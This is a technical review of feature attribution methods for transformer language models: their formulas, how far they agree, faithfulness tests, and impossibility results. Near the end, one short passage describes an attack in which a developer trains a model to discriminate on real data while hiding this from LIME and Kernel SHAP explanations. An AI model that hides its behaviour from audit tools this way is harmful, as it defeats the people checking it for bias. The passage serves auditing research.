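# Consistency of Feature Attribution Methods Across Transformer Model Families

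## What gradient and perturbation methods measure

A feature attribution method scores how much each part of a single input contributed to a trained model's output. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens, which are words or word fragments. People who build or audit models use these scores to check, for instance, whether a loan classifier reacts to an applicant's income or name. Most attribution methods are either gradient methods or perturbation methods. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change if a token's internal representation changed by a tiny amount. Perturbation methods delete or replace a token, run the model again and record how much the output changes.

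Much of the older evidence about these methods comes from image classifiers and from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Most current models belong to other families, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A family is a set of models of different sizes that share a name and, largely, an architecture and a training recipe. Suppose a team has checked, on a BERT classifier, that a gradient method that needs little compute picks out the words the classifier depends on and gives much the same answer as deleting words one by one. If the team then moves to a Llama model, whether it can keep the method without repeating the check depends on what exactly each method computes and on what "the same answer" means.

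### What a transformer computes

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer architecture that all these model families share. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In modern models, a normalisation step rescales the vector before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After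 the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, each position can attend to the whole input, while in decoders such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a decoder, therefore, only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

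The two types also tend to be used for different tasks, which affects attribution at least as much. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a fine-tuning paradigm from a prompting paradigm. Under fine-tuning, developers add a classification layer to a medium-sized model such as BERT and train it on labelled examples. Under prompting, users give a larger model instructions or examples in plain text. That model may be a base model, which has only been pre-trained, or an assistant model, which has been further trained on instructions and human feedback. Attribution always explains one chosen number, $f(\mathbf{x})$. For a fine-tuned classifier, this is normally a class score. For a prompted decoder, it may be the logit of the next token, the log-probability of a whole answer, or the difference between the logits of two candidate answers.

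### Scores from gradients

Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $\mathbf{x}_i$ is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, often thousands, and there are two simple ways to boil it down to one number. The gradient norm takes its length:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_p$$

where $p$ is usually 1 or 2. This measures sensitivity. It is never negative, so it cannot separate a word that supports a prediction from one that counts against it. Gradient × input takes a dot product instead, and keeps the sign:

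$$A_i^{\text{G×I}} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

Gradient × input follows from a first-order Taylor expansion. If the embedding moves from $\mathbf{x}_i$ to $\mathbf{x}_i'$, the output falls by roughly $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x}) \cdot (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_i')$. Setting $\mathbf{x}_i' = 0$ gives gradient × input, which is therefore a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. The estimate is exact when $f$ is linear.

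Neural networks are not linear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example of what can go wrong: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both gradient scores are zero as well, although the input plainly raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy was integrated gradients (IG), which collects gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$, a reference input that stands for absence, to the real input:

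$$A_i^{\text{IG}} = (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimated takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. For text, they suggested the zero embedding as the baseline; a padding token is another option.

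### Scores from changing the input

Occlusion, also known as erasure or leave-one-out, needs no calculus. Remove token $i$, or put a baseline token in its place, and take the difference:

$$A_i^{\text{occ}} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

Occlusion requires $n+1$ runs of the model for a prompt of $n$ tokens. It removes only one token at a time, with all the others in place. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either one may change the output very little, so both get low scores.

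LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many tokens at once, in random combinations. A mask $z$ records which tokens stay (1) and which go (0), and $v(z)$ is the model's output on the masked text. LIME then fits a simple model $g$ to these results. For a text of $d$ tokens it is usually the linear one, $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$, with the coefficients that make the weighted squared error smallest:

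$$\min_{w}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[g(z) - v(z)\big]^2$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ determines how much each masked text counts, and texts closer to the original typically get larger weights. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the score of token $i$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. The average change over all possible orders is its Shapley value:

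$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations, about a million for 20 tokens, so programs estimate it by sampling. They can draw random token orders or use Kernel SHAP, which reuses LIME's regression with the weight $\pi(z) = (d-1)\big/\big[\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)\big]$, where $|z|$ is the number of tokens kept. With four tokens, a mask that keeps one or three of them has weight 0.25 and a mask that keeps two has weight 0.125. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these formulas, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every mask.

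Functions small enough to solve by hand show how much the methods differ. The three below come from Sundararajan and colleagues and from Sarpong and Commey, and the baseline is zero for all three.

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
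| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |

Every entry in the table is correct. The gradient methods differ from the perturbation methods for the minimum, but for the product, gradient × input matches occlusion and integrated gradients matches Shapley values. The answers also depend on the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(1,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives $(0,1)$, because only the second variable now differs from the baseline. A finding that "gradients agree with perturbations" therefore means little unless the two methods and the baseline are specified.

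Using these methods on real text requires further choices, which Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe for Captum, a widely used open-source attribution library, in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. In their running example, a model continues a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, with his hobbies. Deleting "Palm" alone leaves a city that does not exist, so they treat "Palm Coast" as one feature and recommend replacing it with another real city. With sampled Shapley values, "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking, whereas a token-by-token analysis would have split the city's name into separately scored parts. The choice of method also depends on access, because gradient methods need the model's weights, while perturbation methods need only its outputs.

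### The same two ideas inside the model

Instead of an input token, one can score an internal component, such as a single attention head or the feed-forward block of one layer. Activation patching is the perturbation method for this. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again, except that one component's activation comes from the clean run. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that component carries relevant information. A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no effect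 and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With made-up values of 4 for the clean run, −2 for the corrupted run and 1 for the patched run, the component scores 0.5.

Researchers use patching to check estimates that need less compute, but its results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted and how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, swapping the key words for similar ones and adding random noise to their embeddings. When they patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They recommend swaps because a swapped prompt, such as one about the Colosseum, still resembles the text the model was trained on. They also prefer the logit difference to plain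 probability, which can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them takes 144 extra runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once. For a component with activation $\mathbf{h}$ and a measure $m$, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

$$(\mathbf{h}_{\text{clean}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, m(\mathbf{x}_{\text{corrupted}})$$

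Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. The formula is the earlier Taylor expansion, with activations in place of embeddings and the corrupted prompt as the starting point. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect that activation patching measures directly, just as gradient × input estimates the effect of occlusion with a zero embedding.

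Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also runs backwards through the network, but for certain operations it replaces the chain rule with a rule for sharing out "relevance". It starts with the output score as the total relevance and passes it down layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ splits its relevance among the neurons $i$ that feed it, so that $R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}^{(l,l+1)}$, and the total stays constant from the output down to the tokens. Sarpong and Commey note that one standard version of LRP coincides with gradient × input when the network has only ReLU activations and no bias terms. Transformers also contain attention and normalisation, and for those operations the choice of rule matters.

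"Perturbation-based probing" here means changing inputs or activations and observing the effect on the output. In interpretability research, a "probe" is more often a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict, for example, whether a word is a noun. Such a classifier shows what information the states contain, but not whether the model uses it.

### Agreement, faithfulness and stability

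Agreement is the similarity between two methods' scores on the same model and the same input. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The plot was not good", and two methods return these invented scores:

| | The | plot | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Method B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

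$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation of these scores is 0.42. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Without ties it simplifies to $\rho = 1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$, and here it is 0.8. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that both methods pick, which here is 1 for $k=2$ but 0 for $k=1$. The same two lists of scores can therefore appear to agree almost perfectly or not at all, so a correlation from one experiment is hard to compare with an overlap from another.

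Some researchers report the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. It is lower than the overlap when the lists match only partly. For example, two top-3 lists with one token in common have an overlap of 0.33 and a Jaccard coefficient of 0.2.

Ranks and top-$k$ lists are popular because raw scores from different methods have different units. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. All but one said the raw values of different methods are not directly comparable, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them cared about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

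Two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the extent to which scores reflect what the model actually relies on, and the usual tests delete text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two of them. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability of the predicted class $j$, and let $r$ be the top-scored tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

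Suppose the classifier gives "The plot was not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Without "not good" the probability falls to 0.55, and with "not good" alone it is 0.93. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.40 (higher is better), and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.02 (lower is better). To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies sufficiency and an averaged deletion score to six current models, with the response fixed in advance.

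Faithful scores need not look sensible to a person. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a precision-recall measure). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.122 on a fact-checking dataset and 0.487 on one of short sentence pairs, so the level of these numbers depends heavily on the model and the data. It is therefore safer to compare a method's lead over random scores, or its rank, between families than to compare raw values. Like occlusion, these tests remove words, and a sentence with missing words may be an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. A drop in probability may partly reflect that.

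Stability, a property of one method on one model, means that slightly different inputs get similar scores. If replacing "plot" with "story" barely changes the prediction but changes the top-scored word from "not" to "The", the method is unstable there. Sarpong and Commey's survey formalizes stability by bounding the change in the scores by a constant times the change in the input, $\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert \le L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$.

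Methods that rely on sampling can give different attributions each time they are run on the same input. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this on 20 news classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Kernel SHAP's attributions had not stabilised for any of the 20 at 100 samples per input, but had for all of them at 150. Captum's default was 25. Other methods needed different numbers of samples for different classifiers. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, so the exact figures will not carry over to transformers. But a sample size that is enough for one model may still be too small for another, and the resulting noise would look like disagreement between methods.

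### Three ways to compare model families

Müller and colleagues point out that an attribution depends on the model, the input and the method. The meaning of "consistent across families" therefore depends on which of these a study varies.

Consistency across model families can mean that two methods agree to a similar degree within each model. For example, a researcher computes the Spearman correlation between gradient × input and occlusion on a Llama model, does the same on a Gemma model, and compares the two correlations. If both are 0.3, the methods are consistent across families in this sense, even though they agree poorly within each model.

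Consistency can also mean that the same method ranks first in every model family. To test this, researchers rank the methods by faithfulness in each family and compare the rankings. The team that moved from BERT to Llama mostly needs this kind of consistency, since it wants to know whether its chosen method is still a good one. Measuring agreement between methods is not enough to answer that, because two methods can agree less in the new family while one of them stays as faithful as before.

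Consistency can also mean that the models rely on the same words. To test this, a researcher applies one method to two models and compares the scores to learn about the models rather than the method. If a Llama model and a Qwen model use different words to classify a review, a perfect method should return different scores for them.

Studies of this last question must first deal with tokenizers, which split the same text differently. *ABLE* (2026), a technique for comparing language models by their attributions, divides each token's score evenly among its characters, then adds up the character scores for each word, counting a space as part of the word before it. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits " spending" into " sp" and "ending", with scores of 0.3 and 0.6, while another keeps it whole, with a score of 0.9. Each character gets 0.1 in both cases, so the eight letters of "spending" add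 up to 0.8 and the space's 0.1 goes to the previous word.

Results so far are mixed. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on two sentence-pair tasks. They then compared the models' top words under LIME and under SHAP, using the Jaccard coefficient. Overlap was generally low, even though the accuracy of the smallest and largest models differed by only about six percentage points on one task and three on the other. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found much more agreement. For 16 models from six families, they used gradients to measure how strongly each token influenced the predictions that followed it, and removed the average effect of position. Each model's scores correlated at 0.77 with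 the consensus of the others.

The two findings are compatible. Maiorca and colleagues ranked all the tokens of a natural document by their influence on every later prediction, so a broad division between influential and negligible words is enough for a high correlation. Rai and colleagues examined a handful of words behind a single decision. They used a strict measure, and the sampling noise in their methods lowers the overlap by itself. Models may well be influenced by broadly the same words in a text and still differ on the few that decide a classification.

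Low overlap between two families' attributions is also not enough to show that the families differ. Müller and colleagues trained 20 news classifiers with the same architecture on the same data in the same order. The classifiers' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, but their attributions often differed widely. A comparison between Llama and Qwen therefore needs a baseline for how much attributions differ between two training runs of one model before anyone can attribute the remaining difference to the family.

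## Why two methods can disagree about the same model

Attribution methods disagree partly because they are defined differently, and simple functions show how much of this disagreement to expect before we compare model families.

### A linear model

Attribution methods can agree exactly when the model is linear, $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, and the baseline is zero. A text classifier that adds up its word embeddings and applies one set of weights has this form. The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient × input gives $w_ix_i$. Integrated gradients averages the same constant along its path and multiplies it by $x_i - 0$, which also gives $w_ix_i$. Setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$ no matter which other features are present, so occlusion and Shapley values give the same result.

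The plain gradient can rank features differently from gradient × input, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of someone's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. If the person invests 10,000 in the first and 500 in the second, gradient × input gives contributions of 10,500 and 5,000, which reverses the order. The rankings differ because the gradient measures how much each additional euro would add to the forecast, while gradient × input measures how much of the forecast capital comes from each investment.

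The choice of baseline can make methods disagree even on a linear model. With a nonzero baseline $x'$, integrated gradients and occlusion both give $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, while gradient × input gives $w_ix_i$ because its formula fixes the baseline at zero.

### Two functions that flatten out

Ancona and colleagues also rewrote occlusion as an averaged gradient. With a zero baseline,

$$A_i^{\text{occ}} = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_1,\dots,\alpha x_i,\dots,x_d)\, d\alpha$$

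Each method in the table below therefore multiplies the input by a gradient, and they differ only in where they measure it.

| Method | Where it measures the gradient | $\min(1, 2x)$ at $x=1$ | $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | At the real input only | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | While feature $i$ alone goes from 0 to its value | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | While all features go from 0 to their values together | 1 | (½, ½) |
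| Shapley values | While features go from 0 to their values one after another, averaged over all orders | 1 | (½, ½) |

The function $\min(1, 2x)$ flattens out like the earlier $1-\max(0,1-x)$, so its gradient at the input is again zero. The other three methods again measure the full rise from 0 to 1.

The second function comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Either feature alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. When occlusion removes $x_1$, $x_2$ keeps the output at 1, and the same happens in reverse, so both features score zero. Integrated gradients lowers both features together. The slope for each is 1 only while their sum is below 1, which is half the path, so each scores ½. In Shapley's random orders, whichever feature arrives first gets the full 1 and the other gets 0, so each also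 averages ½.

Which methods agree therefore depends on the function. In the first example, gradient × input is the only one of the four methods that differs. In the second, it matches occlusion exactly, and both give zero to the only two features that matter. A model behaves like the second function on a review that contains both "dreadful" and "awful" if either word alone is enough for a negative verdict.

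Transformers can produce both effects. In a two-class classifier, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Redundant attention heads and normalisation can flatten the response further.

### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues called this "the disagreement problem" and measured it on four datasets, which were tables of personal data on criminal defendants and on loan applicants, a set of news texts and a set of photographs. They compared six methods, namely LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They gave the sampling methods enough samples for the attributions to stabilize, or far more than earlier work had recommended, so sampling noise explains little of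 the disagreement they found.

On the defendant data, with a neural network and seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several individuals. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed strongly with both gradient × input and integrated gradients. The investment example showed the same split between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions.

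On news texts, by contrast, the methods did divide into gradient-based and perturbation-based groups, with the gradient methods agreeing better with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words held the same rank in both lists. However, the classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that transformers replaced, so these correlations do not indicate what level to expect in Llama or even BERT.

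The unit of analysis also had a large effect. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored whole patches of the image, and their scores correlated at 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their scores correlated at 0.001. The two pairs differ in method as well as unit, but the gap is still a reason to use the same units when comparing methods. Units can also differ in text, where one study may score word fragments and another whole phrases.

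Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Each method fits a different neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the clusters with one idea. They treat an attribution as a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, that approximates $f$ around the input $\mathbf{x}_0$:

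$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, \mathbf{x}_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits $f$ there. Eight popular methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. The plain gradient uses vanishingly small random noise. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and gradient × input does the same with a factor close to 1. All three match the gradients of $g$ to those of $f$. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off, weight the resulting masks differently, and match the outputs of $g$ to those of $f$.

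Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. If $f$ is itself linear, this distance is zero and the conflict disappears, as in the first example above. The proof builds the bad neighbourhood around an input that makes the explanation fail, so it may be one that no user cares about. In practice, the theorem implies only that calling a method "the best" is meaningless until someone specifies the input changes whose effects the explanation should predict.

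That choice is awkward for text because it depends on which change to a word is being studied. A word that is either present or deleted is a binary feature, for which Han and colleagues recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. But if the question is what would happen with a different word in its place, the feature has many possible values, and they conclude that none of the eight methods suits it. Their criterion is that a method should exactly recover $f$ when $f$ is simple. A language model is not simple, so meeting the criterion is a minimum requirement rather than evidence of faithfulness.

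### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more pessimistic result about integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods that estimate Shapley values. The result concerns using an attribution to infer how the model behaves near the input. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

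The theorem covers every method that is linear as well as complete, with scores that add up to the change from the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user has two hypotheses about how the output depends on feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping $g^{(0)}$, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability of correctly choosing $g^{(1)}$. Then, for any decision rule,

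$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores ½ on both and already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as the class of ordinary ReLU networks does.

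Suppose two models each take a single feature, with input 1, baseline 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also passes through $f(1)=1$. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, although a small increase in $x$ raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The proof generalises this example by showing that any model can be altered further from the input, without changing its behaviour near the input, so that the score takes any chosen value. The plain gradient does distinguish the two models, since it is +1 for A and −1 for B, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always detects sensitivity to small enough changes.

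Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived functions. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether each method could identify if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

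Still, the theorem is a worst-case statement about a class of models, so it does not show that integrated gradients fails on a particular trained Llama model. It also does not cover gradient × input, occlusion or LIME, which are not complete in general. And it has little to do with what happens when a word is removed, which is the question most people ask about text. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features only if they have more than a few values, and a word that is either present or absent has two.

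The theorem also does not show that methods must disagree, since two methods can both fail the task with identical scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it when they cite it for the claim that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. The theorem applies to both integrated gradients and Shapley values, and these methods agree on both functions in the table above.

The theorem does not hold for linear models, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes, in a different framework, that common explanations become informative if the model can be assumed to be robust or simple. Querying the model directly can also avoid the problem. For ten features of a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of real sensitivities, with no false alarms. That many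 runs would take a lot of compute for a large language model, but testing the deletion of one word takes only one extra run.

### When disagreement is evidence about the model

Sarpong and Commey argue in general terms that if methods measure different things, their disagreement may reveal nothing about the model. They consider a disagreement informative only to the extent that the two methods share a baseline, a path, a perturbation distribution and a value function, which defines the output when some features are missing. They recommend that researchers first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units of text, then compare value functions and baselines, and then measure each method's approximation error using more compute. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

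Two methods can disagree because they measure the model's output on different scales, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a two-class model has a logit difference of 5, which drops to 3 without one word and to −1 without another. The occlusion scores for the two words are 2 and 6 in logits, but about 0.04 and 0.72 in probability. The order is the same, but the second score is three times the first in logits and about eighteen times in probability. Switching scales could therefore change the Pearson correlation with another method a good deal, even if the model and text stay the same.

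Taken literally, though, the principle is too strict, because two methods that share all of these choices are the same method and can differ only through numerical error. Disagreement between methods that differ on purpose can be informative. With a zero baseline, gradient × input and occlusion always agree on a linear model, so if one gives 0 and the other 1, the model is nonlinear there. If two words each get an occlusion score of 0 and a Shapley value of ½, they are probably redundant. Researchers can use such pairs of methods as a diagnostic if they know what each method measures and hold everything else fixed.

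Knowing that two methods measure different things doesn't tell users which quantity to trust, and they may still need to know that before acting on an explanation. The right quantity depends on what they want to know, and they can often find the answer directly by running the model. In the earlier example, the reviewer who wrote "dreadful" and "awful" wants to know whether deleting "awful" would change the verdict, and the occlusion score of zero correctly tells her that it wouldn't. An auditor wants to know whether the classifier relies on insults at all. Zero scores for both words would mislead him, so he should delete the two words together.

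When a researcher runs the same two methods with the same settings on a Llama and a Gemma model, the methods' definitions differ by the same amount both times. A change in agreement therefore points to the models, as long as sampling noise is small. Using the same settings can be hard, however, because BERT's training uses a special mask token that can stand for a missing word, and Llama has no equivalent. A difference in agreement may also stem from how developers trained the models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to reduce disagreement by adding agreement between methods to a model's training objective, which suggests that training may also change agreement unintentionally.

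### Deletion tests are partly circular

Common faithfulness tests closely resemble occlusion, so they can favor it when used to decide between two methods. Comprehensiveness for a single top token $i$ is $m(x)_j - m(x\setminus i)_j$, which is the occlusion score itself. If the test and occlusion use the same output and remove tokens in the same way, no other method can score higher on this single-token test, because occlusion ranks tokens by the quantity the test measures.

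The advantage is no longer guaranteed with more than one token. For example, $f = \min(1, x_1+x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$ equals 1.1 at $(1,1,1)$. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.1) and ranks the minor feature $x_3$ first, while integrated gradients gives (½, ½, 0.1). The test results below break ties in favor of $x_1$.

| | Comprehensiveness, top 1 | Comprehensiveness, top 2 | Sufficiency, top 1 | Sufficiency, top 2 |
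|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so each method does better in two columns. Which method does better depends on how many tokens the test selects and whether it removes or keeps them.

Han and colleagues found the same dependence on real data. They explained neural networks that predicted life expectancy or loan repayment, then changed the features that each method had ranked highest or lowest. When they set features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input performed best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient performed best, although the models and explanations were the same. Evaluating explanations of a language model only by deleting words therefore favours some methods over others.

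Out-of-distribution inputs add to the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that separated the effect of such inputs on a network's score from the effect of a faulty model or method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Bilodeau's theorem shows that the axioms do not guarantee useful answers either. For text, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, report a finding by Zaman and Belinkov that comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour perturbation methods, which they attribute to noise from out-of-distribution inputs. If one model family handles broken sentences better than another, the same method may get different faithfulness scores in the two for that reason alone.

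Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme case, an attack by Slack and colleagues. A developer can train a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP create. Both methods then return explanations that don't show the discrimination, and a deletion test that used similar inputs could fail in the same way.

Deletion tests are still useful. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà chose them because Chan and colleagues had found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better than other well-known tests at telling faithful explanations from random ones. A method that does no better than random scores has a problem whatever the test's bias. The bias matters most when a gradient method and a perturbation method score similarly, which is when users most want to know which is better.

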